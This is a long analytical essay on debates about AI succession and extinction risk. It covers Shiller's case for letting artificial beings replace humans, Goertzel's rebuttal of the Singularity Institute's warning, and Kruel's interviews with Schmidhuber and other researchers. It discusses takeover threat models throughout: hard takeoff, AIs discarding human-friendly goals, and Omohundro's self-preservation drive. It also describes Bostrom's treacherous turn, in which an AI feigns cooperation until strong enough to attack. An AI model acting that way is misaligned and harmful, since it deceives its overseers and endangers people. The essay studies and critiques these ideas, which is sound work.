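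Shiller's argument begins with harm to future generations. Most people think it would be wrong to worsen global warming for a small gain now, even though the decision would also change who is born, so that people in the hotter world would owe their existence to it. The decision seems wrong because it chooses a future with much worse lives. Shiller sees no good reason to care about making the future worse but not about making it better. He concludes that if we can greatly improve future lives with a fairly small sacrifice, we should, even if those lives belong to different beings. In his view, artificial creatures could live better than humans and use fewer resources, so the decent thing would be to leave the resources to them.

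Shiller rules out force and suicide. Humanity would die out gradually, over generations, and he doesn't want to stop anyone from having children. The last humans would have their artificial progeny for company. He thinks improving humans instead would be harder than starting afresh, since evolution didn't make our bodies easy to fix. Some people value humanity for the diversity it adds, and he replies that artificial creatures could vary much more than we do. He would also allow a token number of humans to remain in small communities.

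Shiller's paper doesn't defend the involuntary end that the Singularity Institute warned about. It doesn't really contradict Yudkowsky either, because Shiller assumes that designers can build in whatever matters, while Yudkowsky's argument is about how hard that would be. The paper therefore offers little reassurance to an AGI builder who doesn't know how to choose a machine's values.

Crealectics' *The Naivety of Transhumanists* (2019), a blog post criticizing Shiller, argues that humans have been improving their lives by becoming more artificial since they invented language and writing. That is true, but neither invention led people to stop having children.

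The requirement that replacement involve little sacrifice is easier to challenge. If most people care whether humanity lasts, giving up its survival is a large sacrifice, even if it involves no physical suffering. Shiller replies that attachment to our species resembles the biases people have had in favour of their own sex or race. The comparison is convincing against somebody who would mistreat a conscious machine for being a machine, but less so against a couple who want a child. Few people would call them prejudiced for having one when they could have spent the money on making a stranger happier.

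Shiller's argument also depends on humans and machines competing for land and energy on Earth. Artificial creatures that could live elsewhere would have little need for the planet, and arguing that they should be given it anyway would require a much more demanding principle than Shiller's.

Shiller accepts that readers may treat his conclusion as a reason to reject one of his assumptions, and he calls it very reasonable to doubt that we could ever know whether a machine was conscious. That doubt weighs heavily against his proposal because extinction is hard to reverse. If people chose to let machines replace them and the machines turned out not to be conscious, that choice would have created Bostrom's uninhabited society.

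### Replacement arguments in 2025 and 2026

Some of the recent arguments give machines more moral weight or more power without requiring humans to disappear. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, review three books on the possibility that insects and AI systems are, or soon could be, sentient. If sentience is central to moral standing, the interests of AI systems might together outweigh ours. For example, a trillion machines that each counted for a hundredth of a person would have the combined weight of

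10¹² × 0.01 = 10¹⁰

people, which is more than everyone alive. This supports succession without any claim that machines are better than us, since they need only be sentient and very numerous. But it doesn't follow that they could take whatever they needed. A city's interests outweigh those of one family, and the city still may not kill the family for its land.

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, argues that people should give AIs most high-stakes decisions once the AIs are aligned, coherent and well tested. The AIs' values would then change as they reflected. Testing them first partly addresses Yudkowsky's worry, because they would at least start with decent values. The effect of reflection is harder to assess. If there are moral truths, reflection may be how the AIs find them, but if value is fragile, it could lead them to abandon something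 essential one small step at a time. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) treats humanity's willingness to give up setting its own goals as a danger in itself, and warns that an ideology favouring this surrender could soon gain support.

Writers also disagree about whether a good successor would replace humanity at all. Torres points out that Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use "human" to include non-biological descendants with at least our moral status. Such machines could kill every member of our species without causing human extinction in this sense, though Torres says the killing would still resemble genocide. Sauchelli similarly considers whether some AIs could count as some of us. Finneron-Burns argues in *‘Humanity’* that what we mean by humanity depends on what we value about humans. That seems right, so a definition can't settle whether replacement would be bad.

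Murilo Vilaça and Andrea Lavazza have proposed artificial successors as a kind of insurance in case humanity dies out anyway. Torres objects to this as "digital eugenics", and Vilaça replies to Torres in *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments* (2026). The idea of insurance appeals even to some opponents of succession, such as Panickssery, who agrees that it would be worth trying to build a worthy successor if our extinction were nearly inevitable. But a machine capable of succeeding humanity might itself cause human extinction.

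## Goertzel's October 2010 essay against the Singularity Institute's warning

About three months after *A Cosmist Manifesto* appeared, Goertzel published the essay *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, which the IEET also carried. He had mostly asked in the book what would make a posthuman world good, but the essay was a reply to people who thought his own project would kill them.

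Goertzel had recently written a blog post about his AGI work, and readers influenced by the Singularity Institute had filled the comments. They told him that creating an AGI without a proof of its Friendliness was essentially the same as killing everyone, and that they hoped OpenCog would fail. One of them compared going ahead without being 100 percent sure of safety to committing the Holocaust. Other readers emailed to ask for a clear statement of his views, and he agreed, partly because he had been the Institute's Director of Research.

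Goertzel objected to the Institute's warning about AGI, which he called the "Scary Idea", but not to most of its other work. He praised its conferences for inviting speakers who disagreed with the Institute.

### The four premises

Goertzel complained that he had never seen a clear argument for the Scary Idea, although he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written about it. So he put one together himself, from four premises:

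1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would very probably not be friendly to humans.
2. Human value is complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values could quickly come to have little respect for them.
3. A hard takeoff is fairly likely once AGI reaches a certain level of intelligence, and humans would have little hope of stopping it.
4. Unless it starts from a provably Friendly design, a hard takeoff will very probably produce a machine that doesn't respect humans' right to exist.

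Goertzel agreed that anyone who accepted all four claims should be frightened. He found the first reasonably plausible but wasn't convinced. He thought that enough real-world intelligence might bring a sense of connection with the universe that discourages a mind from squashing other minds.

A LessWrong user called ciphergoth posted extracts from the essay in *Ben Goertzel* (2010), and a long discussion followed. One commenter defended this hope by arguing that cooperation with humans could benefit a machine forever, so an intelligent machine wouldn't give it up for a one-time gain. Another brought up comparative advantage, the principle that someone who is better at everything can still gain from trade. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still does better to hire the secretary and spend the time operating. Several commenters replied that the surgeon can't turn the secretary into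 a second surgeon, whereas a superintelligence might be able to turn the matter in human bodies into something more useful to it. This reply seems right, because trade gives a selfish machine a reason to keep people only for as long as it can't easily replace them.

Goertzel doubted the second premise. He said human value had changed over time, already took many forms, would keep changing along with AGI, and was "fairly robust". A commenter in the *Ben Goertzel* thread compared our values to a mountain, which can withstand any weather but not a fall into the Sun. The commenter replied that human values usually take generations to change, while an AGI might transform the world in weeks.

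The meaning of "robust" is also in question here. Yudkowsky's claim in *Value is Fragile* was about how good the future would be, so Goertzel can't answer it by pointing out that values change unless he also assumes they will change into good ones.

Vladimir Nesov objected to this assumption in *Value Deathism* (2010). "Deathism" is a LessWrong word for accepting death as desirable because it seems unavoidable, and Nesov thought people were accepting changes in human value in the same way. He quoted the economist Robin Hanson, who had agreed with Goertzel that it was all right, if not ideal, for our descendants' values to differ from ours. Many past changes in values look like improvements. People once burned cats for entertainment, and hardly anyone wants to go back. But we judge those changes by the values we ended up with, and people could do the same after any change. Goertzel's answer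 to the second premise therefore includes a small dispute about values, although he presents it as a matter of likelihood.

Goertzel thought a hard takeoff was possible but didn't know how to estimate the odds. He considered one very unlikely before an AGI had obviously shown the intelligence of a very clever human, and he expected progress to that point to be fairly gradual. A commenter replied that physicists took years to achieve nuclear fission, but the chain reaction is very fast, and understanding it would not have protected anyone in Hiroshima. Goertzel could answer that gradual progress gives people time to decide whether to start the reaction at all, which is a real advantage if they are able to stop.

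On the fourth premise, Goertzel had no strong sense of how a takeoff from an apparently friendly AGI would turn out. He thought the outcome would depend on features of the AGI that researchers could identify only by experimenting with early systems.

Goertzel was much more worried about "nasty humans" using early AGIs for massive destruction, or hastily building a superhuman AGI that then did harm of its own accord. One commenter asked whether this was different from the Scary Idea. Another compared the difference to that between fearing that people will misuse nuclear weapons and fearing that the first nuclear reaction will set fire to the atmosphere. People can guard weapons, but if the second fear is correct, nobody should start a reaction. But Goertzel's hastily built superhuman AGI fits the second fear, because it does the harm itself, so he accepted that part of the warning for careless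 builders while rejecting it for himself.

### Did he contradict the Manifesto?

Nearly all of this argument is about how likely the catastrophe is. Goertzel accepted that AGI could wipe out humanity, and wrote, "I certainly don't want to see the human race wiped out!" A few months earlier, in the Manifesto's chapter on extinction, he had written that if humanity's survival violently contradicted broader values, the values would take precedence.

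A suspicious reader could conclude that Goertzel had softened his views for a frightened audience. He was answering people who had accused him of planning mass murder, so he had a reason not to mention his view that humans are not uniquely important.

But his wording in the IEET essay fits the Manifesto well. He wanted humanity to continue if some people preferred to stay human, but he didn't say that it must. This applies the book's principle of choice to people who would rather be left alone. In both works, he would not object if everyone freely chose to become something else.

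The essay is therefore consistent with the book. Goertzel told his critics that he wanted them to survive, but he left out what he would give up for their survival if it ever conflicted with joy and growth. In the book he had called such a conflict extremely unlikely. If he was right, the omission hardly matters, but if the Institute was right about the danger, people would want to know how firmly the builders were on their side.

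One commenter in the *Ben Goertzel* thread went much further than Goertzel, saying they were "not particularly tied to a human future". They would be willing to create an AGI that killed everyone else except a few tame humans and left the commenter to grow cabbages, or even one that killed the commenter too. When somebody pointed out that such a machine might spend the rest of time calculating digits of pi, the commenter admitted that this was possible and that they had assumed it would do something more worthwhile. This is clearly a dispute about values, and Goertzel's essay contains nothing like it.

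### Why he doubted that anyone could prove an AGI safe

Goertzel also thought nobody could provide the mathematical proof the Institute was asking for. A proof about a real machine depends on assumptions about the physical world, and physicists have revised such assumptions before. As a deliberately outlandish example, he added that no proof could rule out aliens waiting for us to reach an IQ of 333 before coming to eat us.

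A more serious difficulty is that the proof would need an exact definition of "safe" or "friendly". Goertzel thought people understand human values largely through experience and empathy, and can't write most of them down. An AGI would probably learn them best by spending time with people, which is hard to turn into a guarantee.

Even the purely mathematical problem looked hopeless to Goertzel. He had sketched a design called GOLEM that he considered closer to a provably Friendly AI than anything the Institute had made public, but it needed far too much computing power to be practical. He suspected that any AGI running on realistic hardware would have to be somewhat unpredictable.

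On LessWrong, several people answered that this was no reason to go ahead. They argued that being unable to find a plan known to be good doesn't make a less understood plan good, and that someone who believes a safety proof is impossible might just as well conclude that nobody should build AGI. Another commenter replied that a plan with some chance of being good can still be worth trying. The response was that almost every AGI without a proof would turn out badly, so the chance was close to zero. But this more or less repeats Goertzel's fourth premise, and he had already said he saw no good argument for it.

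A commenter in the *Ben Goertzel* thread more usefully suggested that there are many options between hoping for the best and waiting for a complete proof. The commenter thought a proof that complex would be as likely to contain mistakes as the program itself, but that researchers could still take precautions, such as not publishing everything they discovered. This would have been a real change for Goertzel, whose project was open source.

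### Artificial toddlers

Goertzel wanted to build and study early AGI systems rather than wait for a theory. He suggested artificial toddlers, scientists' helpers, video game characters and robot maids. Researchers would examine their ethics as well as their thinking and gradually develop a theory of both. Humanity would then decide together whether to build a superhuman AI, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over everyone.

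Engineers usually learn about a new technology this way, but the Institute's supporters thought that the experiments could be fatal. One commenter, arguing from experience of ordinary software, said that programmers are very bad at predicting what a complicated program will do in situations they haven't tested. They normally run it, see what goes wrong and fix it. If a self-improving AGI has a mistake in the part meant to keep it from killing people, they may not get a second attempt. The AGI might be able to repair its other faults, but it wouldn't try to repair a fault in its goals, because judged by those goals nothing would be wrong.

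Others found it absurd to treat testing as the dangerous option. They thought anyone able to build an intelligent machine should also be able to build something to restrain it during tests, and that a team looking for a proof might lose to one that wasn't.

Goertzel's plan is reasonable if early systems are too weak for a hard takeoff, as he believed. Companies have since released AI systems far more capable than an artificial toddler, and none has caused the hard takeoff his critics feared, so he seems to have been right about the first stage. The collective decision at the end of the plan would be harder. He gave no method for making it, and a company that had spent heavily on the first stage would have strong reasons not to wait for a method.

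### How low the chance would have to be

Goertzel wrote that "pointing out that something scary is possible" is very different from having an argument that it is likely. This is true, but a disaster doesn't have to be likely to be worth avoiding. Most people would refuse to board a plane with a 5 percent chance of crashing, even though it would probably land safely.

A commenter in the *Ben Goertzel* thread put this in numbers. Suppose that continuing to develop AGI is worth 1 if it goes well and −1,000,000 if it destroys humanity, and that stopping to work on safety is worth 0. If the chance of destruction is 1 percent, the expected value of continuing is

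(0.99 × 1) − (0.01 × 1,000,000) ≈ −9,999.

Even someone who gives this estimate only a 1 percent chance of being right, and otherwise sees no danger, gets an expected value of about −99. With these stakes, going ahead breaks even only if the chance of destruction is about one in a million. Goertzel needed an argument that the chance was that low, but he said he couldn't estimate the odds of a hard takeoff and had no strong sense of how one would end.

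The commenter concluded that Goertzel should accept the Scary Idea unless he was certain the chance was very low. That goes too far, because the Scary Idea is that AGI without a proof will *probably* kill everyone. A person can reject that and still think a 1 percent chance is much too high. Goertzel's essay works fairly well against the Institute's claim about probability, but it doesn't show that he should keep building.

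One participant objected that the calculation was Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of heaven is worth any earthly sacrifice. The reply was that 1 percent isn't tiny, since things with a 1 percent chance happen all the time. Another participant warned against treating ignorance itself as a reason for extreme caution, because the same reasoning would justify spending all our money on defences against murderous aliens and killer vacuum cleaners. This is a good objection to arguments based only on ignorance, but supporters of the warning had at least some reasons for thinking that a powerful machine might be dangerous.

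A better defence of Goertzel is that stopping isn't perfectly safe either. The calculation gives stopping a value of 0, which assumes that nobody else would build AGI in the meantime. Suppose instead that humanity has a 2 percent chance of destruction if a careful team continues and a 3 percent chance if it stops and leaves AGI to careless teams. The careful team should then continue, even though 2 percent is 20,000 times the break-even chance. To use this defence, Goertzel would need to show that OpenCog made the world safer, which its open code makes doubtful.

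### Deaths from waiting

Goertzel replied to the comparison with the Holocaust by arguing that advanced AGI would surely help to cure diseases and extend life, so people who avoided building it because of speculative worries were "killing my grandma". He was half joking, but he meant the argument. He also suspected, as in the Manifesto, that people would need AGI's help to survive their other inventions.

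The cost of delay is easy to estimate roughly. A commenter in the *Ben Goertzel* thread gave a figure of 150,000 deaths a day, which comes to about 55 million a year. The world had about 6.8 billion people at the time. If AGI would prevent every one of those deaths, and if only people already alive count, a one-year delay is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of extinction by more than

55 million ÷ 6.8 billion ≈ 0.8 percentage points.

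This is generous to Goertzel, since no technology would end all deaths in its first year, but he still has a serious argument. If a year of safety research lowered the risk by only a tenth of a percentage point, more of these people would die because of the delay than would be saved by it. The figure is very different if future generations count, because extinction would prevent their lives too.

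Goertzel's doubts about proof are why he doesn't demand a guarantee, and they also suggest that a delay would achieve little. Someone who expects safety researchers to make good progress should be much more willing to wait.

In *Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book of that name, Goertzel (2015) credited Bostrom with separating what is best for one person from what is best for humanity. Goertzel had a fair chance of being alive in 2030 but not in 2300, so the arrival date of a helpful AGI mattered a great deal to him. He admitted that the difference might be small for humanity as a whole. The argument about his grandma is strongest for people whose relatives are alive now.

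### The AGI Nanny

In the 2010 essay, the Nanny was only one of three options. Goertzel argued for it at greater length in a 2012 article for the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* and defended it again in the 2015 review. The Nanny resembled the steward he had described in 2004. It would be temporary, keeping order while more advanced AGI developed at a measured pace.

By 2015, Goertzel was also arguing that nobody could stop all dangerous technologies without a global police state, which would be unethical and probably wouldn't work. He acknowledged that a Nanny would be a kind of police state too, but thought it would differ from historical ones because it would be compassionate and provide material abundance. He thought it might emerge partly by itself, from AI tools that let people across the internet watch one another.

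Even a kind police state would be hard to get rid of if it became cruel. People would need to solve much of the safety problem before they could trust the Nanny with control, and Goertzel's doubts about guarantees apply here as well. He could argue, probably correctly, that a Nanny only somewhat more intelligent than people would be easier to test than a superintelligence. But it would have to be powerful enough to restrain every government and company on Earth, so a mistake in it could be disastrous even if it never became smarter.

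### The 2015 review and open-ended intelligence

In 2010 Goertzel named Bostrom among the well-informed people who didn't accept the Scary Idea. After reading *Superintelligence*, he decided that Bostrom was presenting the same idea more rigorously and soberly than the Institute had, but with no stronger arguments. By the time he wrote about the book, Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates had publicly expressed alarm about AI.

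Goertzel accepted more of the Singularity Institute's argument than his tone suggests. He agreed that superintelligence was very likely possible, and that machines could probably reach it by improving themselves. He thought the move from human-level AI to a world-transforming change might take less than sixteen years. He also agreed that a human-level AGI with human-friendly goals would very probably stop pursuing them if it could modify itself freely, and partly agreed that its new goals would have little to do with human values. He disagreed mainly with the last step, that humanity would then quite likely die.

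One of Goertzel's targets was the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's claim that a mind's intelligence puts almost no limit, in principle, on what it ultimately wants. Goertzel replied that the laws of thermodynamics also allow your head to turn spontaneously into a three-headed robotic chicken with a passion for Chairman Mao, and nobody worries about that. He wanted to know which goals real machines would have, and argued that they would be nothing like random minds because they would begin as systems that people had built and taught.

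This answer is better than the one Goertzel gave in 2010 because it questions whether the first premise is relevant. But a mind can be far from random and still have the wrong goals. If a self-modifying AGI is likely to abandon its original goals, as he believed, it may also abandon what people taught it.

He made a similar point about self-preservation. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had argued that almost any advanced AI would try to preserve itself and its goals, since it could hardly achieve them otherwise. Goertzel imagined a machine that can design any successor it likes competing with one that can design only successors that remain recognisably itself. The first has more options and so will probably win. He didn't expect such a simple competition, but if one took place, his argument would give people more reason to worry, because a machine that kept its commitment to protect humans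 would be at the same disadvantage as one that kept its identity.

Bostrom had also described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and attacks once it is strong enough. Goertzel saw no reason to think this especially likely and suggested looking for it in experiments with less intelligent systems. Such experiments could reveal crude deception, but an AI that kept cooperating until it was strong enough to attack would pass them.

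Goertzel's broader answer relied on "open-ended intelligence", an idea from David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas of the Global Brain Institute in Brussels. Bostrom and Yudkowsky, he said, think of an intelligent machine as something that maximises a reward, so they worry it will pursue a foolish goal with enormous skill. Weinbaum and Veitas see intelligence as a process of growth with no goal fixed in advance. A growing child, for example, develops new interests as well as getting better at pursuing what it wanted as a baby. Goertzel and Muehlhauser had already argued in 2012 about a superintelligence devoted to a goal as silly as maximising Mickey Mouse, which Goertzel thought very unlikely to arise.

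If he is right, the universe is unlikely to end up full of paperclips. But the open-ended machine is no safer for legacy humans than the paperclip maximiser, because it could outgrow any goal, including that of leaving them alone. Goertzel accepted that there were no guarantees. He suggested that people ask how to take part in the growth of intelligence so that they genuinely feel "part of what is to come", rather than try to keep an AGI's first goals in place forever.

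Here Goertzel returned to the question of value, which he had mostly left out in 2010. Bostrom had written that in a fast takeoff people would notice nothing until the game was already lost. Goertzel asked, "What is the game?" He didn't see why creating new minds had to be a contest between us and them. Like Minsky, he hoped that humans would merge with machines. His question is fair for people who do merge, but someone who stays human and dies in the takeoff has clearly lost something, whatever the survivors feel they are part of.

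Goertzel also distinguished personal goals, goals for humanity, and Cosmist goals such as spreading life, joy and growth through the cosmos. He said Bostrom had written mainly about goals for humanity. Goertzel thought the conflict between humanity's goals and Cosmist ones largely disappeared once people considered what they could realistically do, because both gave them reason to develop technology sensibly and avoid a global catastrophe. That is true of choices about research policy, but it would stop being true if a builder had to choose between a promising successor and the people it would displace. Goertzel had already given his ranking for the most extreme version of that choice in the Manifesto.

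In a 2015 review, Goertzel judged the odds of advanced AGI killing everyone to be "not that high" and the odds of AGI saving people from terrorists with other advanced technologies to be "pretty high". He called these judgements subjective and said he couldn't prove them. He also criticised Bostrom and Yudkowsky for using words like "probably" when they had no basis for a number.

### Indifference, and "everyone dies"

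In *Never work with children … or humans*, an account of a podcast interview with Goertzel, Chace reports that Goertzel disagreed "profoundly and vehemently" with Yudkowsky's view that superintelligence would probably cause our extinction. Yet Goertzel also said that a superintelligence would most likely be indifferent to us, although in 2015 he had argued against giving indifference a high probability. The Institute had feared indifference all along. His disagreement with the warning now depends mainly on whether such a machine would have any use for what we need to live. In the 2015 review he had suggested that very advanced AGIs might go elsewhere and leave us alone, but said we could no more predict this than ants could predict what human settlers would do to their colonies.

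In the interview Goertzel also said a rigidly goal-driven approach to AI would probably produce the outcomes Yudkowsky fears. He was reassured because he thought this approach much less likely than an open-ended one to reach superintelligence. He believed Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had strong faith in reward maximisation and was rushing to build a superintelligence. By Goertzel's own reasoning, people would have cause for alarm if a company working that way got there first.

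In a 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone will die. Goertzel, in *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, recalled that Yudkowsky had visited his company Webmind in New York in 2000, hoping to persuade the staff to stop, or at least to think hard about safety. In a reply to the book quoted by Clark (2025) in *Why Yudkowsky is probably wrong*, Goertzel conceded that nobody can be certain AGI won't cause human extinction, but he called the leap from there to "everybody dies" a "tremendous failure of imagination". In a 2026 debate with de Garis, he was still discussing whether a superintelligence would be indifferent or compassionate.

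He had drawn this distinction between the possible and the likely in 2010, and it is still a good answer to anyone who treats extinction as certain. But it doesn't establish what level of risk is acceptable for a builder to take. Few people would let a stranger take a one-in-fifty risk with their children's lives, even though most would say those odds are not that high.

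## What Jürgen Schmidhuber and others told an interviewer, 2011 to 2012

Unlike Goertzel, most AI researchers didn't know the Singularity Institute's people and hadn't read their work. In 2011 Alexander Kruel began emailing researchers to ask what they thought about risks from AI. Kruel, who posted on LessWrong as XiXiDu, wasn't a journalist or an academic, and he described his project as an informal interview for a community blog. He had donated to the Institute a few times but suspected that its arguments might only sound convincing. *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020) lists his interviews from 2011 to 2013 and reprints the email he sent.

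### Who answered, and what Kruel asked them

Kruel wrote to people with many citations, AI researchers with Wikipedia pages, authors he found by searching for technical terms, and anyone LessWrong readers recommended. He drafted his first letter to Marvin Minsky but never published an interview with him. He decided not to write to de Garis and saw no need to ask Goertzel because people already knew Goertzel's views. So the series leaves out the two AGI researchers who had argued most openly for Cosmism.

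Most of the people Kruel wrote to hadn't replied by the time he published Schmidhuber's answers, and a few replied but asked him not to publish. One said they might be more forthcoming in private in a bar. Another worked for a company that didn't allow staff to take part in such interviews. Kruel eventually interviewed 37 people, most of whom found human extinction from AI implausible, according to *Kruel AI Interviews* by AI Impacts, a group that studies forecasts about AI. AI Impacts classified 27 of the 37 by field and counted only ten as AGI researchers.

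Kruel changed the wording of his question over time. He asked Schmidhuber how likely it was that badly done AI would wipe us out. Later he asked about "human extinction", and explained that "badly done" meant an AGI that could modify itself and that nobody had proved safe. Then Kevin Korb, who worked on machine reasoning at Monash University, pointed out that humanity is certain to die out eventually, so Kruel added "within 100 years".

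These are conditional questions, and many people don't seem to have answered them that way. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 1 percent chance that anyone will build such a machine, and a 50 percent chance that it would then kill everyone. The answer to Kruel's question is 50 percent. But a researcher who simply thinks about how worried to be will probably reply with something closer to

0.01 × 0.5 = 0.5 percent.

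A reply of "near zero" can therefore come from someone who thinks the machine would be deadly but doesn't expect anyone to build it.

The questions annoyed some LessWrong users. Somebody edited the description on the series' LessWrong wiki page to call the interviews "unreflective" and "poorly thought-out", according to the page's edit history. Kruel replied in LessWrong's *Talk:Interview series on risks from AI* that he had twice asked the community to improve the questions and had changed them both times.

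Kruel never asked whether it would be bad if machines replaced humanity, a more serious gap that his critics missed. His wording, with phrases such as "badly done AI" and "friendly to us and our values", presupposed that it would be. Anyone who would have welcomed replacement had to say so unprompted, in an email to a stranger who was asking about extinction. Kruel also wanted to introduce researchers to the risk, not just learn their opinions of it. The answers are good evidence of what these people thought, but not of how common any opinion was.

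### Schmidhuber's self-improving machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber ran an AI research group at IDSIA, an institute in Switzerland, and wanted to build an optimal scientist and then retire. Kruel published his interview with Schmidhuber in 2011 as *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*. Asked how likely AI was to wipe us out, Schmidhuber answered, "Low for the next few months." But he thought it quite likely that within a few decades an AI would take only hours or days to raise itself to massively superhuman intelligence. Goertzel doubted such a hard takeoff, but Schmidhuber expected one, mostly because some of his group's work seemed "almost there".

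He meant the Gödel machine, a design he had published in 2003 for a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that chooses the rewrites. It makes a change only after it has found a proof that the change will be useful according to its utility function, the rule that scores how well things are going. The owner can supply any utility function.

Before its first rewrite, the machine can rely on a search method invented by Marcus Hutter. If the fastest program that provably solves a problem takes time *t*, Hutter's method takes at most about

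(1 + ε) × *t* + *c*,

where ε can be as small as you like and *c* is a fixed delay for that type of problem. The catch is the size of *c*. If it were a billion years, a sum that should take one second would take a billion years and one second. The method would be efficient only for problems that took far longer than a billion years anyway. Schmidhuber knew this very well, and he joked that the delay was the only reason not to quit computer science research immediately.

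He expected practical Gödel machines fairly soon. The most capable AI systems built since then aren't Gödel machines, but his argument about safety doesn't depend much on the design, as long as users can choose a machine's goals.

### Why he thought friendly AI was doomed

Kruel asked whether researchers should work out how to make AI provably friendly before they built AGI. Schmidhuber replied with a passage from one of his papers, in which he wrote that all attempts to ensure that there will be *only* provably friendly AIs "seem doomed". His argument goes like this:

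1. Somebody will publish code for a practical self-improving AI that accepts any utility function.
2. Many users will give their AIs many different goals, and these will often conflict with human goals.
3. The AIs will compete, and the laws of physics and the supply of resources will decide which goals help an AI to multiply and dominate.
4. Only survivors promote their values, so the survivors will define which values are good "in hindsight".

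The first three steps are predictions, and they support the Singularity Institute's warning more than they count against it. Schmidhuber expected a fast takeoff and thought many of the resulting machines would have goals that conflict with ours. Unlike the Institute, he thought nobody could prevent this.

Schmidhuber didn't rule out building a friendly AI, though it would be only one machine among many. His design makes building one look easier, since a Gödel machine whose utility function rewarded human survival would reject any rewrite that removed that goal. Goertzel expected a self-modifying AGI to lose its original goals, but Schmidhuber's machine would keep them unless it could prove that changing them served those same goals. Somebody would still have to write human values down as a utility function, which Yudkowsky thought extremely difficult.

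A small calculation shows why that might not be enough. Suppose one AI puts everything it has into growth and doubles its resources every year. A second AI is just as capable but spends a tenth of each year's gain on looking after people, so its resources grow by a factor of 1.9. After a century, the first AI has

(2 ÷ 1.9)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 170

times as much as the second. The friendly AI might still protect people if defending them is cheap, but it would have to do so against a much richer neighbour.

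One reader agreed with Schmidhuber about what would follow if somebody posted the recipe, but was shocked that he didn't draw the obvious conclusion that whoever finds it shouldn't post it. The reader suspected that refusing to publish was unthinkable for academics. Secrecy might only delay the problem, since other people could find the recipe themselves, but a delay would give the makers of a friendly AI a head start.

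Another reader saw a contradiction between a fast takeoff and competition. If an AI can become massively superhuman in a few days, the first one might take control of everything before anyone else has started. Somebody replied that the world is a big place and that an AI without physical means could run into practical obstacles. That may be right, but Schmidhuber's argument works only if those obstacles delay the first machine long enough for rivals to catch up. If they don't, everything depends on the first machine's goals, and trying to make it friendly is the most important project in the world.

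### Whether survivors can make their values good

Only the last step of Schmidhuber's argument concerns value, and it can mean two things. He may have meant that whoever survives will *call* their own values good. That is probably true, but it's no reason to be less afraid. If machines that cared only about copying themselves killed everyone, their approval wouldn't make the result any better.

Or he may have meant that the survivors' values really will be good because they survived. Bostrom's imaginary plague, in which the germs outlive every mammal, is a reply to this. In the calculation above, the first AI wins because it devotes no resources to people, and it would be strange to count that as evidence of its goodness.

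This second reading doesn't favour machines either. If a worldwide movement destroyed every computer and humans lived as farmers for the next million years, their hatred of AI would be the good value because they had survived, and Schmidhuber's life's work would have been a mistake. Since this rule counts the values of whoever wins as good, nobody can use it to decide which side to support before the contest is over.

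Schmidhuber could reply that there is no moral truth above what different beings happen to value, so nobody can criticise the survivors from a neutral position. Many philosophers would agree that there is no such truth. But people who want their children to live don't need a neutral position to act on that wish. They have to choose now, when they can't know what the survivors will think of it.

### What he said later

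Schmidhuber used the same passage in his 2012 reply to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had discussed how people might make a superintelligence safe by giving it the right values or by first running it inside a simulated world. The passage is a fair answer to anyone who relies on every builder to take such precautions voluntarily, but it doesn't show that governments couldn't enforce them.

In 2017 Schmidhuber made a clearer claim about value, that people should be delighted to take part in such a process even though it leads beyond them. He has also called humanity a stepping stone on the universe's way to greater complexity. This is close to Goertzel's idea of growth and hard to reconcile with the view that survivors decide what is good. If nobody can say which values are good until the competition ends, it is too early to be delighted. Schmidhuber seems to have had his own standard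 all along, that a more complex universe is better.

Schmidhuber's delight makes sense for people who share his enthusiasm and expect to be left in peace. People can be proud to contribute to something they will never see, as medieval masons could be when they worked on cathedrals that wouldn't be finished for a hundred years. But the masons had agreed to do the work, and the cathedrals didn't threaten their families.

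He did expect most people to be left in peace. Also in 2017, he said that AIs will care mostly about other AIs, much as humans care mostly about other humans. That is a reason to think the machines won't bother to hunt us down. But, as with the indifferent superintelligence that Goertzel expected, people would be safe only if the machines had no use for what we need to live. Schmidhuber's better argument is that most machines would have reason to leave Earth, because space has far more energy and material. People would still depend on the restraint of the machines that stayed, and in 2011 he had expected competition to reward the AIs that multiplied fastest.

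In May 2023, when many people were calling for a pause in AI development, Schmidhuber told the *Guardian* that nobody could stop it because countries have different goals and wouldn't all join in. This is the inevitability claim again, now based on rivalry between countries instead of on published code. He also thought people shouldn't stop it, since he estimated that about 95 percent of AI research aimed to make human lives longer, healthier and easier. That argument rests on benefits to humans, so someone who cared only about humanity could accept it.

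His position therefore contains all three replies to the warning, and he moves between them without much notice.

### Why most of the others weren't worried

Most of the other people Kruel interviewed thought that extinction was very unlikely, but their reasons varied widely. Pat Hayes, who had worked on AI for decades, put the chance at zero and called the idea "ludicrous", because machines have no ambitions unless somebody deliberately gives them some. Peter Bentley of University College London thought a pot plant was more likely to take over the world. Monica Anderson, who had founded an AI company, answered 0.00 percent. She reasoned that any intelligence must be fallible in a complicated world, so ten people with pitchforks and ten copies of last year's best AI could always unplug the newest one. Staff at IIIM, the Icelandic institute where Kristinn Thórisson worked, were similarly relaxed,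 writing in *Experts’ Answers to Kruel’s Questions on the Risks of AI* that the interview with him and John Laird had helped to dispel some concerns.

Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, gave the most puzzling numbers. He thought there was a 90 percent chance that machines would be able to do about 80 percent of human jobs by 2100. Once they could, he gave a 90 percent chance that one would improve itself to vastly superhuman ability within five years. Multiplying these gives

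0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81,

so he thought superhuman AI was likely by about the end of the century. Yet he put the chance that AI would cause human extinction this century at 0.01 percent. If all of that 81 percent fell before 2100, the chance of extinction given superhuman AI would be only about 1 in 8,000. Perhaps he trusted safety research, since he wanted people to begin it immediately and expand it greatly as AGI came closer. But he gave no reason to think that it would work so well.

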